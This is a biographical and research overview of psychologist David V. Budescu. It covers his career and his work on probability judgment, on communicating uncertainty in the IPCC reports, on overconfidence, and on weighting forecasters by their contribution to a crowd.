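# David V. Budescu: career and research on probability judgment and forecasting

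## Education, university posts, editorial roles and honors

David V. Budescu is a quantitative psychologist and professor emeritus at Fordham University in New York. He studies how people judge and communicate uncertainty, and how best to combine many people's judgments into one. Forecasting researchers know him chiefly for his work on identifying the better forecasters in a crowd and giving them more weight. He did much of the work on identifying them with Mark Himmelstein, who is in the class of 2023 and now at Georgia Tech, according to Fordham's *Alumni Profiles for Ph.D. in Psychometrics and Quantitative Psychology*. Newer papers on measuring forecasters, including *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (2024) and *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), cite that joint work.

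### Some terms

Budescu came to forecasting from psychometrics, the theory and practice of measuring abilities and other mental traits, chiefly by tests. Psychometricians emphasize reliability, which is how consistently a measurement ranks people when it is repeated or split into parts. In their oldest model, an observed score is a true score plus random error, and reliability is the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from differences in true scores.

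A probability forecast gives the chance, from 0 to 1, that an event will happen. Researchers usually score such forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), averaged over events. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way.

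Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a probability of 0.8, about 80% of them occur. The wisdom of crowds is the tendency of the average of many judgments to be more accurate than most of the individual judgments.

Reliability matters for forecasters as much as for school tests, because a ranking of forecasters is useful only if it holds up on the next set of questions. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) compared the best and worst 500 forecasters on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, and found that the gap between the two groups persisted from year to year. This is encouraging, but the evidence is a bit weaker if the ranking drew on the same years as the comparison, because choosing the groups that way guarantees some gap. A better test is to rank people on one set of questions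 and score them on another.

### Haifa and Chapel Hill

Budescu earned a BA in psychology and statistics at the University of Haifa in 1975, then an MA (1979) and a PhD (1980) in quantitative psychology at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. Fordham University's *David Budescu* gives these dates. Neurotree's *David V. Budescu*, an entry in an online family tree of academics that users help fill in, lists a master's thesis under Mark Appelbaum on transforming data before an F test, and a doctoral thesis under Elliot Cramer on Gini's mean difference, a measure of spread.

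Papers from the time reflect both subjects. The F test, a standard test of whether several groups have different averages, assumes that the groups have equal variance. Counts and proportions violate this assumption, so researchers commonly transform the data first, for instance by taking the square root of each count. In *Variance Stabilizing Transformations and the Power of the F Test*, Budescu and Appelbaum (1981) tested such transformations on simulated data. The transformations did not affect the significance level, and in most cases they did not systematically raise the test's power, which is its chance of detecting a real difference.

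In *Approximate Confidence Intervals for a Robust Scale Parameter*, Budescu (1980) constructed confidence intervals for Gini's mean difference, the average gap between two observations drawn at random. Outliers distort this measure less than they distort the standard deviation. He used the jackknife, which recomputes a statistic with one observation left out at a time. Decades later, his research applied the same idea to forecasters, leaving out one at a time. In the 1980 note, Budescu lists the L. L. Thurstone Psychometric Laboratory at Chapel Hill as his address and thanks Appelbaum for comments. Neurotree is the only source for Cramer as his doctoral adviser.

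It is unclear what post Budescu held between his doctorate and Haifa, where biographies have him teaching from 1982. He was working on probability assessment by 1980, the date of a review he wrote with Thomas Wallsten. A report from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, cites that review in discussing how to get experts to estimate the chance of human error. Wallsten was a psychologist at Chapel Hill who spent 30 years on the faculty there and also held a visiting post at Haifa, according to FABBS's *In Honor Of…Thomas S. Wallsten*. *State of the Art—Encoding Subjective Probabilities* (Wallsten and Budescu, 1983) probably grew out of the 1980 review, and by then Budescu's address was Haifa.

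The 1983 paper starts from the idea that the usual techniques for eliciting probabilities from people are instances of the methods psychologists use to scale any other variable. If so, researchers can ask the same questions about a stated probability as about a test score, including whether the same person would give it again. Much of Budescu's later research grew out of that question, beginning with his long collaboration with Wallsten, and later Ido Erev, on probability words and overconfidence.

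### Illinois

Budescu stayed at Haifa until 1992, then worked at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign until 2008. He held tenure at both. The University of Illinois' *Reprints*, a list of his publications, covers a wide range of topics. His papers from the Haifa years include work on equating (putting scores from two versions of a test on one scale) and on how people try, and often fail, to produce random sequences. At Illinois, he studied wishful thinking in World Cup predictions, investors' confidence in their price forecasts, and gambles whose odds are themselves vague. He also coauthored a paper on hormones and cognition in postmenopausal women.

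Budescu's most widely applicable work from this period is dominance analysis, which he introduced in *Psychological Bulletin* in 1993. The method ranks the predictors in a regression, a formula that predicts an outcome from several variables, by how much each one adds to the explained variation when added to each possible subset of the others. One predictor completely dominates another if it adds more in every such comparison. Razia Azen, a doctoral student at Illinois, worked with Budescu on the 2003 account of the method and on a 2006 extension to regressions with several outcomes.

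Neurotree lists eight doctoral students from Illinois, with degrees from 1997 to 2010. Two others besides Azen worked with Budescu on questions that bear directly on crowds. Adrian Rantilla studied how confident people are in a combination of expert opinions, and Stephen Broomell studied why experts' judgments correlate. The second question matters in practice because averaging cancels errors only to the extent that judges make different ones.

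The National Academies' *David Budescu* lists visiting posts at Carnegie Mellon, the University of Gothenburg, the Kellogg School at Northwestern, the Technion in Israel, the business school INSEAD and the Max Planck Institute in Berlin. Fordham University's *Anastasi Lecture 2008* (2008) adds the Hebrew University.

### Fordham and the Anastasi chair

Budescu moved to Fordham in 2008 as the first Anne Anastasi Professor of Psychometrics and Quantitative Psychology. A bequest in Anastasi's name funds the chair. She taught at Fordham from 1947 to 1985 and wrote *Psychological Testing*, which many people consider the definitive text on the subject.

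Budescu's appointment almost certainly dates from 2008, not 2009 as some biographies say. Fordham University reported that the installation took place on "Tuesday, Dec. 2", and that Budescu gave the first Anastasi Lecture afterward. The university's leaflet for the lecture is dated 2008, and 2 December was a Tuesday in 2008 but a Wednesday in 2009.

At Fordham, Budescu joined a large forecasting project as part of a team under Applied Research Associates, a private research company. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, paid for the work through Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), a four-year program to improve forecasts of world events. Anyone with an internet connection could join as a forecaster and choose which questions to answer. Budescu told Fordham University that the aim was to bring in as much diversity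 of opinion, information and background as possible.

His own group worked on two problems. The first was how to display many forecasts at once, for example to show an official who must act within the year how likely 200 volunteers think it is that Cuba's government will change in that time. The group tested which graphs let readers extract the numbers correctly and see how much the forecasters agreed. The second problem was conditional forecasts, such as the chance of some event in Afghanistan if the United States withdrew most of its troops by a given date. Decision makers often want such forecasts, but scoring them is awkward because there is no outcome to check them against if the troops stay.

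Budescu later held a Jefferson Science Fellowship in the Bureau for Management at the US Agency for International Development (USAID). The program lends scientists and engineers to USAID and the State Department, and it named 15 fellows for 2020–21, according to the University of Notre Dame's *LoSecco wraps up year as a Jefferson Science Fellow*. According to the National Academies' profile, Budescu's job was to help carry out the agency's Climate Readiness Plan and annual sustainability plan, and to support the bureau's part in the agency's climate strategy. The profile gives no year, but 2021–22 is most likely, because it places the readiness plan under Executive Order 14008, which President Biden signed in January 2021, and mentions the strategy's development as well as its implementation.

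Budescu had left the Anne Anastasi chair at Fordham University by October 2025, though the exact year of retirement is uncertain. Several profiles, including an older version of Fordham's *David Budescu*, still list Budescu as the holder. The Psychometric Society's *Psychometrics and Quantitative Psychology, Anne Anastasi Professor* is an advertisement for the post, with review of applications to begin on 1 November 2024, which suggests that Fordham knew of the departure by autumn 2024. Fordham's *Betsy McCoach* names McCoach, a specialist in educational measurement, as the present holder. *Dr. David Budescu*, from the Society of Multivariate Experimental Psychology (SMEP), includes an old biography that places Budescu in the chair, but the entry below it, last updated on 8 October 2025, gives the title "Professor Emeritus". SMEP's *Dr. Betsy McCoach*, updated later that month, lists McCoach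 as the chair holder.

### The first Anastasi Lecture

The December 2008 lecture, "A Decision Theoretical Perspective on Psychometrics", started from the premise that people taking multiple-choice tests are making decisions under uncertainty. Test theory had largely left out these decisions, even though the scoring rule and the instructions influence them and thereby change test scores.

The SAT, the American college admissions test, used to deduct a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a five-option question and nothing for a blank. A blind guess is right one time in five, so its expected value is 1/5 × 1 − 4/5 × 1/4 = 0. Guessing therefore neither helps nor hurts on average, provided that people either know the answer or know nothing at all.

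Budescu objected that most people are somewhere between knowing the answer and knowing nothing about it. With a quarter-point penalty for wrong answers, a student who can rule out one of the five options expects to gain 1/4 − 3/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 of a point by guessing among the rest. With two options ruled out, the expected gain is 1/6 of a point. The SAT's instructions nevertheless told students to answer only what they knew. If two students with identical knowledge can each rule out two options on 20 questions, the one who guesses ends up, on average, more than three points ahead of the one who follows the instructions. The test then measures willingness to take risks as well as knowledge. A reliability check would not expose the problem, because a cautious student is likely to be cautious in both halves of the test.

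Guessing only with partial knowledge, and leaving a blank with none, requires students to know which state they are in. This is a matter of calibration, and in Budescu's words "people are very bad at judging their own state of knowledge". He reported research in which students did better when they ignored the instruction and answered everything with whatever seemed most likely. Students who are confidently wrong, rather than unsure, can do worse than chance and lose points by answering, but it would take a good deal of such misinformation to reverse the advice to answer everything. The SAT dropped the penalty for wrong answers in 2016.

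Budescu also argued for five or six answer options, where test designers typically favored three or four. More options make a lucky guess less likely, but the benefit presumably depends on writing extra wrong answers that people would actually choose, which is difficult.

The last target was key balancing, the practice of making the correct answer fall equally often on A, B, C and D. This gives test takers information they can use to guess. In Budescu's "underdog strategy", they answer every question they think they know, count how often each letter has come up, and give the least-used letter for all the rest.

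Suppose a 100-question test has four answer choices, A to D, and each is correct for exactly 25 questions. A student answers 60 questions correctly, of which 17 are A, 16 are B, 15 are C and 12 are D. D must then be the correct answer to 13 of the other 40 questions. Marking D on all 40 would get 13 right, while random guessing would get about 10.

Budescu put the gain at 10 to 16 points, about what people usually get from coaching. The university's account omits the scale, but the comparison with coaching suggests SAT points. Each SAT section is scored from 200 to 800, so the gain would be small for any one student. Still, it doesn't come from knowing the subject, and the trick fails if the test maker assigns answer positions at random. Budescu proposed random assignment, new item formats and an instruction to answer every question.

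Budescu had worked on test scoring before 2008. He and the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel published a decision-theoretic analysis of penalties for guessing in 1993, and in 2005 they and Yigal Attali published a paper on scoring and answer keys, subtitled "a case study in irrationality".

### Journals, societies and the Rapoport volume

Budescu became editor of *Decision*, a journal of the American Psychological Association, in 2019. Jerome Busemeyer announced the appointment that June in Decision Science News (2019). The Society for Mathematical Psychology's *Jerome Busemeyer Wins Lifetime Achievement Award* identifies Busemeyer as the founding editor of the journal, which was established in 2012. It is uncertain whether or when Budescu's term ended. The National Academies' profile describes him as the current editor, but it dates from the time of the USAID fellowship. The same profile lists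 him as a past associate editor of *Decision Analysis* and *Psychological Methods*. He has also sat on the editorial boards of half a dozen other journals covering test theory and decision research, including *Applied Psychological Measurement* and *Organizational Behavior and Human Decision Processes* (1992–2002).

Budescu was president of the Society for Judgment and Decision Making, the main scholarly society in that field, in 2000–2001. He is a fellow of the Association for Psychological Science, the Psychonomic Society and the American Psychological Association's division for quantitative methods, and an elected member of the Society of Multivariate Experimental Psychology. His research on crowds won the Exeter Prize in 2016.

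In 1999 Budescu, Erev and Rami Zwick edited *Games and Human Behavior*, a book of essays in honor of Amnon Rapoport, a psychologist who studied how people behave in strategic games. Rapoport and Budescu had written together for most of a decade, often with Ramzi Suleiman, on resource dilemmas. In these experiments several people each request a share of a common pool without knowing exactly how large it is, and if the requests add up to more than the pool holds, nobody gets anything. Budescu's chapter, written with Suleiman, covers dilemmas of this kind, in which each player has to judge an uncertain quantity and guess how the others will judge it.

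## What probability words mean and why judges look overconfident

Budescu probably began working with Thomas Wallsten while a doctoral student at Chapel Hill, though it is unclear what brought them together. Ido Erev joined them later, almost certainly as a student, since the University of Illinois list shows the three publishing together by 1988 and Ohio State University's *Dr. Ido Erev* dates Erev's PhD in quantitative psychology at Chapel Hill to 1990. Erev then took a post at the Technion in Haifa, the city where Budescu was teaching.

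### A stated probability as a measurement

In their 1983 review, Wallsten and Budescu judged stated probabilities by reliability, internal consistency and external validity, three standards from test theory. Answers are internally consistent if they fit together, as when the chances of rain and of no rain add up to 1. External validity, which includes calibration, is how well the answers match something outside the person's head. They reviewed the evidence separately for nonexperts and for several fields of expertise.

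They also related the findings to the idea that subjective probabilities are vague. A person who has to give the chance of rain may have only a rough range in mind, and picks a number from it because a number is required. Someone who answers 0.6 on Monday and 0.7 on Tuesday may have been careless, or may have had the same vague opinion on both days. Wallsten and Budescu (1995) noted in *A review of human linguistic probability processing* that asking again cannot show which explanation is right. Psychologists therefore needed a way to measure the vagueness itself.

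### The meaning of "likely"

In *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms*, Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues (1986) described each probability word by a membership function, a curve that gives every probability from 0 to 1 a value for how well the word fits it. The value is 0 where the word doesn't fit at all and 1 where it fits perfectly. A word could fit every probability from 0.3 to 0.7 perfectly. The curve isn't a probability distribution, so the area under it need not equal 1.

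Participants saw each probability displayed as a spinner, a circle in which the size of a colored sector shows the chance. In one task, they saw a word and two spinners, and rated which spinner the word described better and by how much. In the other, they saw one spinner and two words, and rated which word described it better.

The researchers fitted a curve for each person and each word from the first task alone. They found that the ratings satisfied the axioms of conjoint measurement, a theory of when judgments are orderly enough to justify putting numbers on them. They then used the curves to predict each person's answers in the second task, and the predictions were satisfactory.

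This is a fairly weak test, as Wallsten and Budescu acknowledged in 1995, because the two tasks are so alike. The curves did well in harder tests. In one experiment, people had to pick the larger of two probabilities as fast as they could, some expressed in words and some in numbers. A model that used the curves predicted the reaction times 70% better than a similar model without them.

A curve can also yield a single number for a word, such as the probability at its peak or the average of the probabilities weighted by membership. Suppose that for one person "likely" has a membership of 0.5 at a probability of 0.6, 1 at 0.7, 0.5 at both 0.8 and 0.9, and 0 everywhere else. The peak is at 0.7, but the weighted average is (0.3 + 0.7 + 0.4 + 0.45) / 2.5 = 0.74, because this person applies the word further above 0.7 than below it.

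Most words covered a wide range even for one person. When the researchers asked for the lowest and highest probability a word could mean, the median gap was about 0.1 for "almost certain" and over 0.5 for "possible". Only a few terms, such as "tossup", had narrow meanings.

Wallsten and colleagues called the differences between people "large but stable", meaning that they reflect how each person uses the word, not just noise. Even the shape of the curve varied. In a 1990 experiment by Budescu and Wallsten, 67% of the curves for "unlikely" had a single peak, and 25% fell steadily from zero. A one-in-a-thousand chance would be a poor example of "unlikely" for people with the first kind of curve, but close to ideal for people with the second. People also differ in the words they choose. In another experiment, 20 participants used 111 different phrases to describe 11 spinners.

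An obvious solution is to set official meanings. The US National Weather Service did this for rain forecasts, where "chance" can mean only 30%, 40% or 50%. Wallsten and two other colleagues tested whether forecasters kept to that meaning outside their own field. On average, the forecasters took "chance" to mean 39% when it described a twisted ankle being sprained rather than broken, which is common, but 18% when it described life-threatening effects from a flu shot, which are rare. Wallsten and Budescu concluded that meanings "cannot be legislated". The result is limited evidence against official scales, because the forecasters had not been told to use theirs for medical judgments.

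Listeners also tend to take a phrase as closer to 50% than the speaker intended. Yet most people would rather give probabilities in words and receive them in numbers. In a survey of 442 students, 65% preferred words for giving probabilities and 70% preferred numbers for receiving them.

### The climate reports

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, expresses the likelihood of its findings in seven fixed phrases and publishes a table of what they mean. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) tested how readers understand these phrases.

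They recruited 223 people from the University of Illinois community, 60% of them students, to read 13 sentences based on the 2007 report. For each sentence, participants gave their best estimate of the intended probability, along with the lowest and highest values it could plausibly have. One group got no guidance, and a second could open the IPCC's table at any time. The other two groups saw a numerical range beside each probability phrase, either the official range or a narrower one within it. Assignment was not fully random, because the first 79 participants could be placed only in the two groups without ranges beside the phrases.

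| Phrase | IPCC meaning | Median estimate, no numbers in the text | Median estimate, numbers beside the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 33% | 17% |

When the text gave no numbers, the typical reader took "very unlikely" to mean one chance in three, the same as "unlikely". A quarter of participants put "very likely" below 70%. Access to the table helped only slightly. Printing numbers beside the phrases cut the share of best estimates outside the official range from 53% to 41%, a real improvement, but misreading was still common.

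The results for the two low-probability phrases are probably less reliable than those for the high ones. To use each phrase equally often, the researchers reworded four sentences, and some became double negatives, such as one calling it very unlikely that heat waves would not become more frequent. A reader who missed the "not" would give a high number. However, Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences among sentences that used the same phrase. They also found no consistent link between people's estimates and their attitudes to climate change, so politics doesn't seem to explain the misreading.

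Their main recommendation was to keep the phrases but print a range beside each use. Authors could narrow the range where the evidence allowed it, writing "likely (66%–85%)" for one finding and "likely (80%–90%)" for another. They also wanted the events to be better defined. Two readers who disagree about what counts as large may also disagree about whether a "large abrupt" change in ocean circulation is unlikely.

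The larger test, in 2014, covered 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016), a paper for an IPCC meeting in Oslo, reports almost 11,000 valid responses. Participants read eight sentences containing probability phrases. Half of the design followed the IPCC's practice of listing the phrases' numerical meanings in a separate table, and the other half put the numbers in the text. In every sample, people took the phrases as closer to 50% than the IPCC meant.

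FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* reports that, overall, 27% of interpretations matched the official meaning when readers had the separate table and 40% when the numbers were in the text. The gains were largest for the extreme phrases, where agreement roughly doubled, from 16% to 32% for "very unlikely" and from 19% to 37% for "very likely". The measure is strict, since a reader who takes "very likely" to mean 89% counts as wrong. But near misses can't account for most of the mismatches, because Fordham University reported that the vast majority put "very likely" at around 70%.

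In *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) tested whether probability words add anything to numbers, using 1,202 participants, a fictional intelligence forecast and NATO's scale of probability terms. Numbers alone worked as well as words and numbers together, and both worked better than words alone. This suggests that the benefit comes entirely from the numbers, though the experiment used only one scenario. Budescu argues for keeping the words on other grounds, mainly that some readers prefer them and that they let authors who disagree about the exact figure endorse the same sentence.

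Another approach is to change the official meanings to match how readers understand the phrases. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) did this in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, using the membership curves from 1986. For each phrase, they built a curve for each American participant from the lowest, highest and best values that person gave, then averaged the curves. They set the boundary between two phrases where their average curves crossed. "Very likely" was 75–100%, "likely" 40–75%, "unlikely" 15–40% and "very unlikely" 0–15%. Between 40% and 50% of British and Australian estimates fell in these ranges, while about a quarter fell in the IPCC's ranges.

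Some of that gain is automatic, because the new range for "very likely" is two and a half times as wide as the old one. But a finding with a 45% chance of being true would now count as "likely", which seems hard to defend in a report for governments.

The IPCC amended its guidelines partly because of the 2009 paper, according to *Communicating about Uncertainty in Climate Change, Part I*, a post on Shaping Tomorrow's World by one of Budescu's co-authors. But in 2014 it was still putting the numbers in a footnote or a box. "I think they are slow in adjusting," Budescu told Mother Jones that year. At Oslo in 2016, he was still asking for a range beside every phrase and new boundaries that didn't overlap.

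### Overconfidence and random error

The membership curves also let researchers score verbal judgments for accuracy. The psychologist Alf Zimmer had argued that people are less overconfident in words than in numbers, because language comes more naturally to them than probability theory. In 1993 Wallsten, Budescu and Rami Zwick had people judge how likely factual statements were to be true, once in words and once in numbers, and used each person's own curves to interpret the words. Excluding answers in the middle of the scale, people were somewhat more overconfident in words, so having to use numbers did not explain their overconfidence.

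Overconfidence was already a familiar result. In a typical quiz experiment, people who say they are 90% sure are right about 70% to 80% of the time. Older research had found the opposite. In those experiments people saw, for example, colored chips drawn from one of two bags. They knew what each bag contained and had to estimate the chance that the chips came from a particular one. Their estimates were usually closer to 50% than the correct answer from probability theory.

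Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) argued in *Simultaneous Over- and Underconfidence* that the same kind of judgment could produce both results. Researchers on the bag problems sorted judgments by the correct probability and averaged the reported ones. Researchers on quizzes sorted them by the reported probability and counted how often people were right. If reports contain random error, the first method makes people look too cautious and the second makes them look too extreme.

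Suppose events with true chances of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 are equally common, and a judge knows these chances but reports them with error. Each of the two possible reports comes up half the time.

| True chance | Reports | Average report |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 or 0.3 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 or 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 or 1 | 0.85 |

If we sort events by their actual chance of happening, the judge looks underconfident. Events with a 90% chance get an average report of 85%, and events with a 10% chance get 15%. This happens because errors near the ends of the scale have more room to push a report toward the middle than away from it.

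The next table sorts the same reports by what the judge said.

| Report | True chances behind it | How often the event happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 0.3 | 0.1 or 0.5 | 30% |
| 0.7 | 0.5 or 0.9 | 70% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 90% |

The judge now looks overconfident. Events the judge calls certain happen 90% of the time, and events the judge calls impossible happen 10% of the time. The judge reports 1 exactly when the error is upward, so the true chances of those events are lower than 1. This is regression to the mean. Psychometricians use the same model for test scores, with a true score in place of the true judgment.

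The example shows that error can make an unbiased judge look overconfident, but not that real judges are unbiased. Critics replied that error could not explain all of the overconfidence in the data. How much it explains depends on how large the errors are. If the events the judge calls certain happened only 80% of the time, error would account for 10 points of the 20-point shortfall, and the other 10 would need another explanation.

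Budescu took up this question in two 1997 papers. The first, with Erev and Wallsten, developed the theory. In the second, Budescu, Wallsten and Winton Au gave a method for testing whether apparent overconfidence in a set of data reflects a systematic bias or is "an artifact due solely to the presence of error". By then they were describing error as one part of the explanation. That seems right, and it is a more modest claim than saying overconfidence is an illusion.

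Lyle Brenner raised a deeper objection in 2000, arguing that it was a mistake to divide overconfidence into a real part and a part due to error, because the division depends on "true judgments" that nobody can observe. Wallsten, Erev and Budescu replied in "The importance of theory".

Brenner's objection has some force for anyone who has to act on the reports. A person who relies on the events our judge calls "certain" will be wrong one time in ten, whatever the cause. But the remedy depends on the cause, because averaging several judges' reports removes much of the random error but leaves any bias they share.

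## Weighting forecasters by what they add to a crowd

A plain average gives the best and worst forecasters in a crowd the same weight. Giving the better ones more weight should help, but only if they can be identified reliably. Budescu developed a method for doing so with Eva Chen, a colleague at Fordham who later moved to the University of Pennsylvania.

### The ACE tournament

IARPA launched the ACE program in 2011 as a contest in which five teams forecast the same world events. Each team submitted a daily forecast for every open question, using whatever methods it liked. There were over 500 questions in four years, according to *Good Judgment Project and the Contribution Weighted Model*, a set of slides by Chen, Lakshmikanth and colleagues. The Good Judgment Project, which Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led at the University of Pennsylvania, eliminated the other four teams after the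 second year.

Budescu started out on a rival team led by Applied Research Associates. The team gathered forecasts from volunteers on a public website, Forecasting ACE, and Budescu and Chen first tested their method on that site's data. Their second test used public data from the European Central Bank. Only the 2016 follow-up, which they wrote with Mellers, Tetlock and Shrinidhi Lakshmikanth, used forecasts from the Good Judgment Project. Chen's move to Pennsylvania probably explains the switch.

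Budescu and Chen date the website's launch to July 2010, but Route Fifty's *Intell site tests crowdsourcing's ability to predict future* (2011) gives the date as July 15, 2011. The later date is almost certainly right, because the site posted 15 to 20 events a month and Budescu and Chen count 104 by January 2012.

### The contribution score

Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, define a forecaster's contribution as the difference that person makes to the crowd's accuracy. The calculation has five steps:

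1. Average everyone's forecasts for a past event, and score the average against the outcome.
2. Remove one forecaster, average the remaining forecasts, and score again.
3. Subtract the second score from the first.
4. Do this for every past event the forecaster answered, and average the differences.
5. Drop everyone whose average is zero or below, and weight the others in proportion to their averages.

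For a forecaster *j* who answered *N*ⱼ past events, the contribution is

*C*ⱼ = (1/*N*ⱼ) × Σ (*S*ᵢ − *S*ᵢ⁻ʲ)

where *S*ᵢ is the crowd's score on event *i* and *S*ᵢ⁻ʲ is its score without *j*. If *C*ⱼ is positive, the forecaster's weight is *C*ⱼ divided by the sum of all the positive contributions. Otherwise it is zero.

The scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better. For a yes-or-no event, the score is 100 × (1 − squared error), so a forecast of 0.5 always scores 75.

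Suppose three people forecast an event that then happens. A gives it a probability of 0.9, B 0.7 and C 0.2. The average is 0.6, and its squared error is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. Lower errors are better, so a forecaster's contribution is the average's squared error without that person minus its squared error with everyone.

| Forecaster removed | Average of the other two | Squared error | Contribution | Weight |
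|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.9) | 0.45 | 0.3025 | +0.1425 | 0.77 |
| B (0.7) | 0.55 | 0.2025 | +0.0425 | 0.23 |
| C (0.2) | 0.80 | 0.0400 | −0.1200 | 0 |

Suppose that for a new event A says 0.3, B says 0.6 and C says 0.9. The plain average is 0.6, but the weighted forecast is 0.77 × 0.3 + 0.23 × 0.6 = 0.37. The weights cut the squared error from 0.36 to 0.14 if the event doesn't happen, but raise it from 0.16 to 0.40 if it does.

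One past event is far too few to justify weights like these. C may have been right that the first event had a 20% chance and just been unlucky. Luck still matters a lot over ten events. Budescu and Chen give the example of a sports league in which home teams win 60% of the games. Over ten games, there is a 37% chance that home teams win five or fewer, in which case someone who always picks the visitors does at least as well as someone who always picks the home team.

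The idea comes from regression diagnostics, where statisticians delete one observation at a time to see how far it changes the results.

A forecaster's contribution to a crowd can differ a great deal from their own accuracy. In an early draft of *Identifying expertise and using it to extract the Wisdom of the Crowds*, Budescu and Chen imagine nine people who give an event a probability of 0.2 and a tenth who says 0.7. The event happens. The tenth forecast moves the average from 0.2 to 0.25 and cuts the squared error from 0.64 to 0.5625, a contribution of 0.0775. If nine people had said 0.9 and the tenth 0.95, the tenth forecaster would have been more accurate but would have contributed only about 0.001, because the average of the other nine was already close to correct.

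The method therefore rewards people who are right when the crowd is wrong. This is useful when forecasters choose their own questions, because answering easy ones adds little to anyone's contribution. But each person has a larger share of the average in a small crowd. So someone who picks unpopular questions will tend to have larger contributions, good or bad, and the formula doesn't correct for this.

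### Volunteers forecasting world events

By January 2012, 1,233 people had made forecasts on the site, on about ten events each. Budescu and Chen computed contributions only for the 420 who had forecast at least ten. Only 37% of these had any forecasting experience. The only reward was a place on a leaderboard.

To test the method on each of the 104 events, the researchers calculated the weights from the other 103. On average, 220 of the 420 forecasters had positive contributions.

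| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Positive contributors, weighted by contribution | 88.3 |
| Positive contributors, equal weights | 86.5 |
| All 420, equal weights | 83.7 |
| All 1,233, equal weights | 83.6 |
| Best 220 by past accuracy, weighted by past accuracy | 80.1 |
| All 420, weighted by past accuracy | 77.4 |

Weighting forecasters by their contribution closed 28% of the gap between the score of the 420 forecasters' simple average and a perfect score. Dropping those with negative contributions and weighting the rest equally closed 17%. So about 60% of the improvement came from choosing whom to leave out, and the rest came from the weights.

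In the draft, Budescu and Chen tested whether the method detected real skill by replacing the forecasts with random ones that had the same average and spread for each event, so that nobody was consistently better than anyone else. The benefit disappeared, and the weighted crowd scored 81.2 while the plain average scored 81.4. This is good evidence that the original gain depended on lasting differences between people.

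The size of the gain is less certain. It fell from 28% to 7% when Budescu and Chen repeated the analysis with a logarithmic scoring rule, which penalizes confident errors more heavily.

The test also used later events to set the weights for earlier ones, which nobody could do in practice. For a stricter test, the researchers took 90 new events from early 2012 and recalculated the weights each time one resolved. Contribution weights beat the plain average on 71 of the 90. The paper reports an improvement of 39%, but the average scores, 83.6 and 87.9, give 26% on the measure used for the first set. The researchers may have calculated a percentage for each event and then averaged them. Either way, the method performed about as well on the new events as on the old ones.

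When only the 16 economic events were used, contribution weights lowered the score from 83.7 to 78.6. This could be bad luck, given so few events and about ten positive contributors for each. It could also mean that few of the volunteers knew anything useful about the economy.

### Professional economists

The second study tested the method on recognized experts. Each quarter, the European Central Bank asks economists at banks and research institutions for the probability that inflation and growth will be within each of several ranges. Budescu and Chen used 52 quarters of forecasts by 90 forecasters, from 1999 to 2011. They based the initial weights on the first year and updated them annually.

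Someone who knew nothing and gave all seven ranges the same probability would score 57.15. For inflation, the economists' plain average scored 57.9, barely better, and contribution weights raised it to 61.0. For growth, the plain average scored 53.4 and the weighted one 54.5, both worse than equal probabilities would have scored. Budescu and Chen concluded that there was "little knowledge for the models to extract".

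Skill was also quite specific to the variable being forecast. Only 27% of the economists made positive contributions on both inflation and growth, while 41% did so on only one. Of the 76 who made at least ten inflation forecasts, 20 beat the know-nothing score and were positive contributors in 92% of quarters on average. Another 15 scored below it overall, so a ranking by overall accuracy would have missed them, but their average contribution was still positive because they did well in some periods.

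The best result for inflation, 62.6, came from weighting the top six contributors equally. With fewer than three, the forecast was worse than the plain average of everyone. Relying on a small group of experts is reasonable, but six was identified as the best number only after the results were known, so a group of six chosen in advance would probably do slightly worse.

The draft had a different second study, on American football, which shows more directly when the method helps. Budescu and Chen took 93 fans' predictions for the 2007 season and created artificial experts by capping the fans' errors at 15 points a game. In crowds that were one-third expert, the method identified all 31 experts by the third week and improved on the plain average by 15%. The gain was only 4% among the experts alone, and among the fans alone the weighted forecast was 2% worse than the plain average. The artificial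 experts were unrealistically easy to find, since they never made a large mistake. Still, the pattern makes sense, because weighting can't help much when everyone is about equally good or equally bad.

### The Good Judgment data

The Good Judgment Project gave a better test of how expertise affects the method, because it varied the forecasters' training and whether they worked alone or in teams. Chen, Budescu and colleagues (2016), in *Validating the Contribution-Weighted Model*, reported that the method performed better with training and teamwork. The gains below are calculated from scores in the slides by Chen and colleagues, which cover people who answered at least 20 questions.

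| Forecasters | Plain average | Weighted by past accuracy | Weighted by contribution | Gain over plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2012–13** | | | | |
| Individuals, untrained | 88.0 | 90.7 | 94.1 | 51% |
| Individuals, trained | 90.6 | 92.8 | 96.6 | 64% |
| Teams, untrained | 90.8 | 93.4 | 95.2 | 48% |
| Teams, trained | 93.1 | 95.2 | 97.2 | 60% |
| **2013–14** | | | | |
| Individuals, untrained | 89.8 | 91.8 | 93.7 | 38% |
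| Individuals, trained | 90.7 | 92.4 | 93.3 | 29% |
| Teams, no facilitator | 95.3 | 95.7 | 95.8 | 10% |
| Teams with a facilitator | 95.1 | 95.1 | 95.7 | 11% |

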